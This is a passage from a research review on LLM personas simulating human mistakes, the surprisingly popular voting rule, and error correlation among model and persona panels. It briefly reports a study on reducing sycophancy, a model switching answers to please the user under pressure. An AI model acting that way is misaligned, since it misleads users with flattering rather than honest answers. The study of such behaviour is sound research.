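
Role-play can also make a model score too low. On a set of third-grade math questions where real pupils averaged 83%, the role-playing methods scored about 50%. Whether the scores were too high or too low, they depended mostly on the model's idea of a generic student and little on the individual learner.

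HACHIMI-II is less impressive at predicting individual answers. On the third-grade questions, it correctly predicted whether a pupil would be right or wrong 75% of the time. Since those pupils were right 83% of the time, predicting "right" for every answer would have done better. On the Brazilian exam, it was correct 63% of the time, while predicting "wrong" for every answer would have been correct 61% of the time.

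For the tutoring conversations, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify each error by the type of knowledge involved, the step where it occurred and its cause. They counted a real error as reproduced only if a simulated error matched it on all three. The share of simulated errors that matched a real one can be calculated from their other figures.

| | Real errors reproduced | Simulated errors that matched |
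|---|---|---|
| Human tutors: role-play with history | 17% | 36% |
| Human tutors: HACHIMI-II | 32% | 37% |
| AI tutor: role-play with history | 11% | 36% |
| AI tutor: HACHIMI-II | 57% | 25% |

With human tutors, HACHIMI-II reproduced nearly twice as many real errors without becoming less precise. With the AI tutor, it reproduced five times as many, but three-quarters of its errors didn't match what the learner did. Invented errors like these would produce false alarms in the persona method.

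Jiang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model no longer having to suppress its knowledge, as it does when acting as a weak student. Predicting a student's mistake requires that knowledge, because the model has to identify where the student will depart from the right method.

Post-training may also favor prediction over role-play, because it discourages false answers. A model can truthfully say that most people would answer "Philadelphia", but answering "Philadelphia" in character means giving a false answer.

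Describing the learner in the third person isn't enough, because the model still usually gives the right answer unless it first spells out what could go wrong. When Jiang and colleagues kept the third-person description but removed the second step, where the system predicts the learner's mistake, average accuracy on the Brazilian exam rose from 38% to 80%. The real students averaged 39%.

### Evidence from adults

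*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026), a study of retirement planning, found the same problem with adults. It used Qwen3, a 14-billion-parameter open model, to simulate people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. One question asked how much €2,000 would grow to after two years at 10% interest. The answer is €2,420. Someone who forgets that the first year's interest also earns interest would say €2,400.

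Given only demographic details such as age, income and education, the model gave the right answer almost every time. About 58% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, which implies that only about 42% of the real respondents answered correctly. Adding each person's answers to about 175 other survey questions reduced the mismatch to 37%, but the simulated people were still more accurate than the real ones.

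The prompt in this study asked the model to predict how the person would answer, rather than to play a role. This supports the evidence from HACHIMI-II that asking a model to "predict" doesn't by itself prevent competence leakage.

Other studies of adults have used "digital twins", models that receive a real person's earlier survey answers and answer new questions as that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans with their twins on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. Each twin had that person's answers to more than 500 questions. The average correlation between a person and their twin was only about 0.20.

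The twins scored 0.748 on a measure of closeness where 1 is a perfect match. A model given only demographic details scored 0.746, a model given no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins' personal information therefore improved accuracy only slightly. Peng and colleagues also list "hyper-rationality" among five ways in which the twins distorted human behavior.

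*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports something similar for anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. The twins showed little anchoring when the model could recall the fact. This is a bad sign for a public persona, which has to give a popular wrong answer exactly when the model can recall the right one.

None of these studies tests a set of popular misconceptions. The questions about interest and the Martian year come closest, and in both cases the simulated public's answers were far too accurate.

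### Asking what most people would say

These results strengthen the case for asking the model to predict what share of people would give each answer, instead of asking it to answer as a member of the public. Grief-Albert and colleagues' results already favored this approach. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study by Meister and colleagues (2025) that also found models better at describing a group's answers than at simulating them.

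Asking for shares also avoids a problem with predicting people one at a time. Suppose 45 out of 100 people would answer €2,420, 35 would answer €2,400 and 20 would say they don't know. If the model has no other information about them, its best guess for each person is €2,420, so it would make that guess 100 times and the simulated crowd would be unanimous. Each guess is reasonable, but together they hide that most people don't give the right answer. A model asked for shares can estimate 45, 35 and 20.

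HACHIMI-II's results suggest that the prompt should also ask which wrong answers people might give and why, before asking what share of people would give each answer. None of these studies tried this with the general public, and the gains from predicting errors were for pupils whose earlier work the model could see.

A model may also overestimate how common a false belief is, because articles that correct a famous myth often begin by saying that most people believe it. Researchers could check this by comparing the model's predicted share for each wrong answer with the real share in a representative sample of people. The questions would need to be factual and include many where the popular answer is right. Even a model that predicts the public's mistakes well may be poor at predicting how other models will vote.

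## The surprisingly popular rule applied to language models

One could apply the surprisingly popular rule to personas by taking the votes from an expert persona and the expected vote shares from a public persona or a crowd prediction. No published study appears to have tried this. The nearest evidence comes from applying the rule, or a similar one, to repeated samples from one model or to groups of different models.

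A direct test would have to check whether the rule rejects correct answers that nearly everyone gives. Suppose an expert persona answers "yes" 90% of the time when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and the model predicts that 95% of the public would say the same. "No" then gets 10% of the votes against an expected 5%, so the rule wrongly selects "no". Prelec and colleagues' proof rules this out for an ideal crowd, but nothing rules it out when one prompt produces the votes and another produces the predictions.

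Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, come closest in form, because they combine role prompts, votes and predictions. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to switch to whatever the user seems to believe. For each true-or-false question, the model writes a group of responses, and each response contains an answer and a prediction of how the group will answer. Training then rewards each response using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec published in 2004 as a way to get honest answers from people:

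reward = ln(actual share of the answer ÷ predicted share) + a term for predicting the group well

In the Philadelphia example, "no" has an actual share of 20% and a predicted share of 8%, so the first term is ln 2.5, or 0.92. For "yes", with an actual share of 80% and a predicted share of 92%, it is −0.14.

After training, the model changed its answer under user pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But all the responses in a group had the same role, such as a school teacher, so the study never compared an expert's answers with a layperson's. The reward also favors the model's own beliefs, so a model that believed Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania would learn to keep that answer.

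### Five voting rules on yes-or-no questions

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule itself on five open models: Gemma-3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. All five date from 2025 and are well behind today's best models. The questions came from four sets:

- BoolQ, with 100 general factual questions
- Com2Sense, with 100 short scenarios that either make sense or don't
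- Predict-the-Future, with 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended
- Humanity's Last Exam, with the 35 expert-level questions that have a yes-or-no answer

Each model answered each question 25 times at each of two temperatures. A separate prompt asked, "What percentage of language models will answer YES to this question?" Another asked for an answer with a confidence rating.

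The researchers compared five ways of combining the 25 samples. The table averages each method's results over the models at the higher temperature. Com2Sense has results for only four models.

| | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Predict-the-Future | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, on average | 72% | 64% | 51% | 20% |
| Majority vote | 74% | 46% | 50% | 19% |
| Most confident answer | 72% | 48% | 52% | 16% |
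| Votes weighted by confidence | 74% | 46% | 51% | 16% |
| Votes weighted by predicted popularity | 72% | 44% | 49% | 19% |
| Surprisingly popular rule | 74% | 50% | 50% | 19% |

None of the five rules beat a single sample by more than about two points on any set, although they used 25 times as many answers.

Accuracy on the forecasts ranged from 41% to 55% across all models and rules, with a margin of error of about ten points on each figure. The models did no better than chance because none of the voters could know the outcome, as with people's football predictions.

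The Com2Sense column looks wrong. GPT-OSS-20B was right in 62.5% of its single samples, but its majority vote was right on only 38.9% of the questions. That is possible only if the right answer was nearly unanimous on the questions where it won the vote and still got about 39% of the samples on the questions where it lost. Votes that close would often change from one run to the next. Yet across the models, the winning answer on Com2Sense differed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. Two other models show the same mismatch, so the rule's apparent gain over majority voting on this set, from 46% to 50%, is weak evidence that the rule helps.

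### Why the rule rarely changes one model's answer

The rule and the majority vote score nearly the same on BoolQ, partly because a model tends to give the same answer each time it is sampled. Over all four sets, the winning answer changed between temperatures in only 2.9% of cases, which suggests that most of the votes were lopsided. If all 25 samples are "yes", the actual share is 100% and no prediction can be higher, so the rule can never overturn a unanimous vote. To overturn a vote of 24 to 1, it needs the average predicted share for "yes" to be above 96%.

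The researchers counted unreadable predictions as 50%, which also makes the rule more likely to pick the majority answer. When the average prediction is exactly 50%, the rule always picks that answer.

Accurate predictions of the vote don't help the rule either. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the models' predicted vote shares followed the actual shares closely, whereas their confidence followed accuracy only weakly. They conclude that models are better at predicting what other models will say than at telling what is true. But the surprisingly popular rule needs predictions that underestimate the correct answer's share of the vote. If everyone predicted the Philadelphia vote almost exactly, no answer would be much more popular than predicted, and small errors in the predictions would decide the result.

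The prompt is also worded to elicit predictions about language models, the group that is voting, whereas the persona method needs predictions about people. A model that correctly names Harrisburg as the capital may well predict that other models will do the same, with few votes for Philadelphia, even if it could also say that most people get this wrong. So the study shows little about whether predicting public opinion would reveal a public error.

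Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using the predictions to flag risky questions rather than to choose the right answer. When the predicted consensus on a question is high, the system could look up the answer.

### The result on Humanity's Last Exam

The paper reports an ensemble accuracy of 5.7%, or two correct answers, on the 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, its smallest set of questions. According to the main text, reversing the surprisingly popular rule, by always taking the answer that it rejects, gave 80% accuracy. An appendix says that the ordinary rule "yields large gains" on this exam.

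These statements can both be true. With two possible answers, the reversed rule is right whenever the ordinary rule is wrong. If the reversed rule was right 80% of the time, the ordinary rule was right about 20% of the time, or on seven questions. If the 5.7% is the ensemble's majority vote, the ordinary rule raised the score from two questions to seven. That is a large relative gain, but random guessing would get about 17 or 18 right.

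The results for single models show no such gain. The counts below convert the published percentages to the nearest whole question.

| | Majority vote right | Surprisingly popular rule right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 of 35 | 10 of 35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 of 35 | 4 of 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 of 35 | 8 of 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7 of 35 | 9 of 35 |
| Total | 33 of 175 | 34 of 175 |

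The rule produced one more correct answer across 175 questions. The appendix also says that the rule lowers accuracy on BoolQ, but the single-model results don't show that either. Three models gained slightly on BoolQ and two lost slightly.

The 80% figure is due more to how the exam's creators chose their questions than to the rule. They tested draft questions on leading models and kept the ones that the models failed. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the exam keeps the other 40. A second model with the same ability but independent errors would be right on about 24 of those 40. A copy of the first model would be right on none, and reversing its answers would give a perfect score because each question has only one wrong answer.

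Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' models were much closer to the copy. Their single samples were right only 10% to 28% of the time and otherwise repeated the earlier models' wrong answer. This is evidence of shared errors, but the scores would be similar if most of the right answers in this small set were "yes" and models generally lean towards "no" on hard questions.

It is not evidence for reversing answers. Reversing the 5.7% ensemble result would give 94% without using the rule, but on BoolQ, where the rule was right 74% of the time, reversing its answers would lower accuracy to 26%. A person with a new question doesn't know whether reversing the answer would help or hurt.

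### Agreement on random strings

To find out where the shared errors come from, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed each model a string of random characters instead of a question and told it to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was right, so any agreement between the models couldn't come from knowledge.

The choices of several pairs of models were still positively correlated. Making the models' output more random, by raising the temperature from 0 to 1, left the overall pattern much the same. The researchers attribute the correlation to shared biases. That seems right, although the test can't show whether those biases come from similar training text or from similar design or post-training. It also can't show how much of the models' agreement on factual questions comes from the same biases. A model may fall back on them when it barely knows an answer, but presumably doesn't need to when it remembers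 the answer.

This is a reason to be careful with agreement between personas on questions that are hard for the model. The expert and public personas run on the same weights, and if two models from different companies can agree on an answer without any basis for it, two personas of one model surely can too.

### Why majority voting wins in Ai and colleagues' model

A second group, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), reached a similar conclusion about the rule through theory in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They consider several models answering many multiple-choice questions, where each model has its own accuracy that is at least as good as guessing. They shuffle the order of the options so that wrong answers are spread evenly over the labels, and they assume that the models' answers are independent of each other given the right answer.

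Nobody asks the models for predictions in this setup. Ai and colleagues work them out from how often pairs of models agree over the whole set of questions. With two options, if one model is right with probability x and another with probability y, they agree with probability

xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

Two models with accuracies of 90% and 80% would agree 74% of the time. So if one answers A, the predicted chance that the other also answers A is 74%. Averaging such predictions over all the models gives an expected number of votes for each option, and the surprisingly popular rule picks the option whose actual votes most exceed its expected number.

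Because these models are usually right, the right answer usually has several votes. Those votes raise the predicted number of votes for that answer. The rule then subtracts the prediction, which lowers the right answer's score.

Ai and colleagues prove that the right answer's average margin is at least as large under majority voting as under the surprisingly popular rule. For K options and N models, the difference is

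sum over all pairs i, j of (Kxᵢ − 1)(Kxⱼ − 1)² ÷ [(N − 1)K(K − 1)²]

where xᵢ is the accuracy of model i. The term Kxᵢ − 1 is zero for a model that guesses and positive for one that does better. Ai and colleagues exclude models that do worse than guessing, but the formula shows what would happen with them. If every model were below chance, the sum would be negative, and the surprisingly popular rule would have the better margin.

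That may be what happened on Humanity's Last Exam. Five independent models that are each right 20% of the time give the right answer one vote on average, 1.5 below an even share. The surprisingly popular rule reduces the shortfall to 0.96, which still leaves the wrong answer ahead. This fits the rise from two questions to seven, but only loosely, because Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked the models for predictions instead of calculating them, and the models' errors weren't independent.

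### How the inverse rule works

To address this, Ai and colleagues change the predictions. Their inverse rule calculates how many votes each option would be expected to get if every other model had answered differently than it did. It then picks the option whose actual votes exceed that number by the most.

Their smallest example has four models choosing between two options. Two of the models are always right and two guess at random. In the hard case, the reliable models choose the correct answer, A, and both guessers choose B.

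For each reliable model, the other reliable model's vote for A implies a 100% chance of answering A, and the two guessers' votes each imply 50%, so the average is 67%. For each guesser, every vote implies 50%. The ordinary prediction for A is therefore 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.33 votes. The inverse rule calculates each reliable model's chance of answering A as if the other had answered B. That lowers the chance from 67% to 33%, and the total falls to 1.67 votes.

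| | A (right) | B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | 2 | 2 |
| Predicted votes, ordinary rule | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Surplus | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Predicted votes, inverse rule | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Surplus | +0.33 | −0.33 |

The ordinary rule picks B and the inverse rule picks A. Across all the ways the two guessers can answer, majority voting with random tie-breaks is right 7/8 of the time, the ordinary rule 3/4 of the time, and the inverse rule always.

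With two options, the inverse rule amounts to adding the ordinary predicted votes to the actual votes instead of subtracting them. Here A scores 2 + 2.33 = 4.33 and B scores 2 + 1.67 = 3.67. In effect, the rule gives more weight to models that often agree with others. It differs from the reversed rule in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study, which picks whichever option the ordinary rule rejects. If all four models answered A, the inverse rule would still pick A, but the reversed rule would pick B.

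The inverse rule can recover a correct minority answer. In a larger example, four models are always right and five guess. Once in 32 questions, all five guess wrong and outvote the other four, but the inverse rule still picks the right answer. It works here because the four reliable models agree with each other on every question, while any two guessers agree only half the time.

This depends on the guessers being independent. The table compares the original example with an invented variation in which the five guessers always agree.

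| When all five guessers are wrong | Separate guesses | Identical guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Actual votes, right–wrong | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| Actual plus predicted votes, right answer | 9.25 | 8 |
| Actual plus predicted votes, wrong answer | 8.75 | 10 |
| Inverse rule picks | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| How often this happens | 1 question in 32 | 1 in 2 |

Five copies of the same guess look just like five reliable models, because the inverse rule sees only that they agree.

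Ai and colleagues also derive the best possible rule for when each model's accuracy is known. It gives each model a weight of ln[(K − 1)x ÷ (1 − x)], where K is the number of answer options and x is the model's accuracy. With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time has 0.41, so the better model can outvote five of the weaker ones. When the accuracies are unknown, the researchers estimate them from how often the models agree, or by treating the inverse rule's answers as correct.

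If all the voters are equally accurate, the weights are equal and majority voting is the best rule. This applies to 25 samples from one model, as long as the theory's assumptions hold. It nearly applies to personas too, because matching an expert's field to the question barely changed accuracy in *Principled Personas*. The weights are also the same for every question, so a voter who is usually mediocre but knows the answer to a particular question gets no extra weight on it.

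### Results on real questions

Ai and colleagues tested the rules on MMLU, UltraFeedback and a dataset from the Indian nonprofit ARMMAN. On UltraFeedback, the models chose the better of two replies to a user. On the ARMMAN data, they predicted whether a woman in a maternal health program would listen to her next recorded message. The researchers took a stronger and a weaker model from each of four families (GPT, Qwen, Llama and Phi) and formed the 16 possible groups with one model per family. The accuracies below are averages over these groups.

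| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 67.4% | 84.8% | 77.1% |
| Surprisingly popular rule | 68.9% | 82.5% | 74.4% |
| Inverse rule | 69.0% | 85.9% | 79.7% |
| Groups where the surprisingly popular rule beat the majority | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Groups where the inverse rule beat the majority | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

The inverse rule gained one to three points on average. The version with estimated weights usually did a little better. But in the group with the strongest model from each family, it scored 90.4% on MMLU, below the best single model's 91.0%. Ai and colleagues point out that nobody could identify that model as the best without the right answers.

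The theory predicts that the surprisingly popular rule will be the least accurate, which is true on MMLU but not on UltraFeedback. A likely reason is that weaker models are biased toward certain answer letters. On the ARMMAN data, GPT-3.5 chose option A 76% of the time and the small Qwen model only 21%, and similar biases appeared on the other datasets. Both rules subtract an expected number of votes, so they discount a vote for A from a model that nearly always chooses A. This correction is useful but unrelated to popular errors. It would explain why the two rules have almost the same accuracy on UltraFeedback whenever a group includes some of the weaker models.

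These gains also provide little evidence about whether the rules recover correct minority answers. With four voters and two options, the agreement formula implies that neither rule can overturn a 3–1 vote. If letter preferences are ignored, the rules can only break ties on UltraFeedback and ARMMAN.

Letter preferences can make the ordinary rule do worse than that. When three strong models agree with each other 95% of the time and all answer A, the expected number of votes for A is 2.9 and the actual number is 3. The surplus is so small that a slight lean towards A in the predictions would make the rule choose the fourth model's answer, even if that model is weak. This may be what happened on the ARMMAN data when the researchers replaced the stronger Llama model in a strong group with one of only a billion parameters. Majority voting slipped from 85.2% to 84.8%, but the surprisingly popular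 rule fell from 84.6% to 72.1%.

Ai and colleagues come closest to testing minority-correct questions with a subset of MMLU, the 13,886 questions on which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. Majority voting answered 17.2% of these questions correctly, the inverse rule 18.7% and the weighted version 24.8%.

At least two of the four votes on each of these questions went to the same wrong option, so the right answer had at most two votes, and majority voting could succeed only by winning a 2–2 tie. If it won half of those ties, about 34% of the questions were tied. The weighted rule's 24.8% could therefore come entirely from breaking ties well, without choosing any answer that had fewer votes. The researchers needed the right answers to select these questions, so nobody could identify such a subset in advance.

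### Do models lack the popular bias or share it?

Ai and colleagues argue that the rule fails because language models are generally more capable than human crowds, so the bias it corrects is much weaker in them. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that it fails because models make the same errors, which leaves no informed minority whose answer the rule could select.

The two explanations mostly concern different questions. The majority is right about 85% of the time on MMLU, so a rule designed to overturn majorities will mainly make answers worse there. This part of Ai and colleagues' account is convincing, and it would also apply to a well-informed human crowd. But it doesn't show that models are free of the bias, and Abdallah and colleagues found signs of it even in Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

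Ai and colleagues' data also count against the independence that their main theorem assumes. On MMLU, GPT-4o was wrong 9% of the time and the larger Qwen model 11%. Even if the other two strong models were wrong 40% of the time, two or more of the four would choose the same wrong option on at most 11% of questions, provided that their errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. The actual figure was 12.6%. The other two models were very probably wrong less than 40% of the time, which would make the gap wider.

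The researchers extend the theory to questions of varying difficulty, where all the models do worse on the hard ones. In the extended theory, no model does worse than guessing on any question, so it still doesn't cover a question like Philadelphia. The inverse rule also did better than majority voting in their experiments with deliberately similar models, such as a strong and a weak one from each of two families. But those results are averages over whole datasets on which the majority is usually right.

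Agreement can still be evidence that an answer is right, even when models share errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between a model's agreement with itself and the correctness of its majority answer in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The correlation was never above 0.6, and it was only 0.21 for a small model on GPQA. Different models can also correct each other. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models from other families chose among one model's candidate answers. In one set of tests, the panel beat a vote among that model's own answers by 8.3 points on olympiad problems and 2.6 points on GPQA. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues make the stronger claim that no rule based on agreement can reliably improve truthfulness when errors are correlated. This claim fits their own four sets of questions better than it fits problems that a model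 can work through.

Neither explanation establishes where the models' shared errors come from. Some may be popular misconceptions that the models picked up from human writing, and a good prediction of public opinion could help expose those. Others may be peculiar to language models. Most people have no opinion on an expert-level question from Humanity's Last Exam, so the wrong answers there are probably not popular beliefs, and a public persona would not help. To tell the two kinds of error apart, researchers would need real people's answers to the same questions, which neither study collected.

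Even a perfect prediction of public opinion can't help if the model gives the same wrong answer 25 times out of 25. An expert persona would first have to produce some dissenting votes. But dissent from a voter that is less accurate than the rest can make the result much worse, as the fall from 84.6% to 72.1% on the ARMMAN data shows.

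## Panels of personas drawn from one model

One way to get more dissenting votes from a model is to have several personas vote on the same question. The personas, such as a skeptic, an advocate and a specialist, are meant to make different mistakes, as three people might. But they all run on the same weights, and voting adds little if they are usually wrong on the same questions.

### What shared mistakes cost

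Suppose three voters are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 34.3% of questions and exactly two are right on another 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. If they always err together, the majority is right on 70%, the same as a single voter.

Error correlation measures where a group falls between these extremes. For two voters who are each wrong a fraction e of the time,

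error correlation = (share of questions both get wrong − e²) ÷ (e × (1 − e))

The middle column below shows an invented case in which the three voters share a single answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest.

| | Independent | Half shared | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two voters both wrong | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Majority right | 78.4% | 74.2% | 70% |
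| Effective votes | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

The last row uses a formula from survey statistics that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied to panels of language models. For k voters,

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)

Independence doesn't help on questions like the Philadelphia one, where most voters are wrong. If three independent voters each have a 30% chance of being right, their majority is right 21.6% of the time. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) models the same effect for repeated samples from one LLM. Voting gained up to 5 points when the LLM answered most questions correctly and lost up to 8 when it answered few correctly. So a panel can recover a correct minority answer only if some of its personas are reliably right where the others fail.

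### An advocate, a skeptic and a domain expert

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) measured error correlation between three personas of GPT-5.5 Chat. Each persona read a claim and a piece of evidence and decided whether the evidence supported the claim. The skeptic looked for contradictions and missing support. The advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences. The domain expert checked that the evidence covered every name, quantity and part of the claim. After the first round, the personas read each other's arguments and could change their votes, and two matching votes settled the verdict.

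Ji used 1,950 examples from six datasets. The last three columns give the error correlation for each pair of personas.

| Dataset | What the claims are | Skeptic and advocate | Skeptic and expert | Advocate and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Wikipedia facts with subtle edits | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| RAGTruth | AI answers based on retrieved text | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia claims and their sources | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
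| HaluEval | Answers that may be invented | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| SciFact | Scientific claims and abstracts | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Composed | Four WiCE claims joined together | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| All six | | 0.516 | 0.645 | 0.858 |

Over all the data, the advocate and the domain expert were nearly redundant, although on VitaminC and RAGTruth the expert's errors were at least as close to the skeptic's as to the advocate's. Putting the average of the three overall correlations into Kohli's formula gives about 1.3 effective votes. This figure is rough because the formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated.

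The personas agree almost perfectly on the Composed set because they reject almost every claim, which makes them wrong on the same examples. A joined claim counts as supported only if all four of its parts are, and the panel accepted just 3.8% of the claims that met this standard. Ji doesn't specify whether the correlations use the votes from before or after the personas read each other's arguments. If they use the later votes, the discussion may have increased the personas' agreement.

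The skeptic differed from the advocate on WiCE and SciFact, but its dissent had little effect because the advocate and the expert outvoted it whenever they agreed. These are the two datasets where the panel scored below a single GPT-5 mini without personas, by 2.0 and 4.4 points, although the first gap could be chance. On VitaminC the panel scored 8.5 points above GPT-5 mini but 1.3 points below a reasoning model. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the personas, because Ji never ran a single GPT-5.5 Chat without them.

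### Practitioners and lay readers

More varied personas might do better. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) wrote 31 personas, divided into two groups, for the task of deciding which of two stories is more like a third.

- The 18 practitioners mostly had a professional way of reading. They included a literary critic, a psychoanalyst, a postcolonial critic, a feminist literary critic, a fact checker and a data scientist.
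- The 13 lay personas were everyday characters, such as a nurse, a taxi driver, a tour guide, an eighth-grader and a football player "not sure why you got this task". One was a 16th-century pirate.

Each persona answered 200 questions ten times on each of three open models. The "combined" rows below pool the votes from all three models.

| | Practitioners | Lay personas |
|---|---|---|
| Combined: average persona | 71.0% | 71.7% |
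| Combined: error correlation | 0.388 | 0.461 |
| Combined: majority vote | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-14B: majority vote | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B: majority vote | 74.1% | 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b: majority vote | 60.2% | 59.1% |

The practitioner personas were slightly less accurate individually than the lay personas, but they gained 5.0 points from voting, compared with 3.6 for the lay personas, so their final score was higher. Upravitelev and colleagues describe the practitioners' errors as 19% less correlated, but the lay correlation is 19% higher than the practitioners', which makes the practitioners' 16% lower.

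This fits the theory that voting helps more when errors are less correlated, but the final scores differ by only 0.7 points, or one or two of the 200 questions. On Gemma, the lay personas scored higher. When the researchers drew 13 practitioners at random to match the size of the lay group, the practitioners averaged 75.8%, with a 95% interval that included the lay personas' 75.3%.

Some of the gain from voting probably comes from repeated sampling rather than from the personas. When Qwen3-14B answered the same question ten times as the same persona, it gave its most common answer only 83% of the time on average, so a vote would smooth out random variation even if all 31 prompts were identical. The published results don't include a vote over identical prompts for comparison.

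In a fact-checking study, giving a model several roles improved its accuracy, but no more than asking it the same question five times. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave a 9-billion-parameter model 300 claims with evidence. A single reading got 186 right. A vote of five readings, with the evidence in a different order each time, got 196 right. The researchers also tried a procedure in which one role proposed evidence, another looked for counter-evidence and a third audited both. They used its verdicts where it reached one and the single reading's elsewhere, which got 195 right with about as much compute as the vote.

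### Changing the model instead of the persona

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared personas against repetition and against a mixture of models. It tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The personas were different kinds of expert, such as a mathematician and a careful logician.

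The first column of figures gives the best average accuracy each kind of panel reached by voting, at any size from 2 to 16 members. The other two columns cover ARC, a set of school science questions. The last column measures how much the panel's written reasoning varied, and is 1 if every member writes the same thing.

| Panel | Best vote, all benchmarks | ARC accuracy | ARC variety of reasoning |
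|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 65.5% | 81.3% | 1.20 |
| One model, different personas | 66.0% | 81.5% | 1.35 |
| Different models, no personas | 71.5% | 83.8% | 1.25 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 87.5% | 1.52 |

Within one model, using personas added half a point over repetition alone, while mixing models added six. On ARC, personas changed the reasoning about three times as much as switching models did, but accuracy hardly changed. The personas seem to have reached mostly the same answers through differently worded reasoning, which is a good reason not to judge a panel's independence by its explanations.

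The single-model scores are averages over the three models, so the mixed panel may have gained partly because the stronger models outvoted the weakest. Personas also added over five points once the models were mixed, which the paper's theory doesn't obviously predict. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, a mixed panel of 16 scored 78.2% when all its members shared one persona and 81.5% when they had different ones.

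Different models also make correlated errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of over 350 models to measure a second kind of error correlation, which is how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, such pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Choosing the strongest models for a panel therefore tends to make it less diverse.

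For popular errors, whether voters choose the same wrong answer matters more than whether they fail on the same questions. If two voters fail on a hard question but choose different wrong answers, their votes can still cancel out. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

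Kohli had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to Ji's. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models provided about 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, any three of them would provide about 1.7, compared with roughly 1.3 for Ji's three personas. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

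Rewording Kohli's prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the number of effective votes almost unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 1.9. Kohli didn't test personas but suggests they could in principle change the pattern. Kohli estimates that ten human votes on the same items would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. However, those people defined the right answers, since an answer counted as right if most of 100 annotators had chosen it.

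### Human crowds and model crowds

*Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) compared people with models on a task with known correct answers. Respondents rated how likely it was that a news headline was real. Half of the headlines were real, and in the other half the researchers had swapped the groups mentioned, for example by exchanging "men" and "women".

They measured diversity with a score called Q. For two respondents,

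Q = (both right × both wrong − only first right × only second right) ÷ (both right × both wrong + only first right × only second right)

where each term is a number of headlines. If two respondents are each right on 60 of 100 headlines and err independently, both are right on 36, both are wrong on 16, and each is the only one right on 24, so Q is 0. If both are right on 50 and both wrong on 30, Q is 0.875, while the error correlation is only 0.58. Q values therefore can't be compared directly with the correlations above.

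The accuracies for groups below are for groups of eight.

| | People | Models | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Q (lower is more diverse) | 0.387 | 0.855 | 0.548 |
| Average individual accuracy | 55.0% | 61% | |
| Simple average of the group | 61.1% | 65.2% | 64.1% |
| Average with learned weights | 74.9% | 70.1% | 77.7% |

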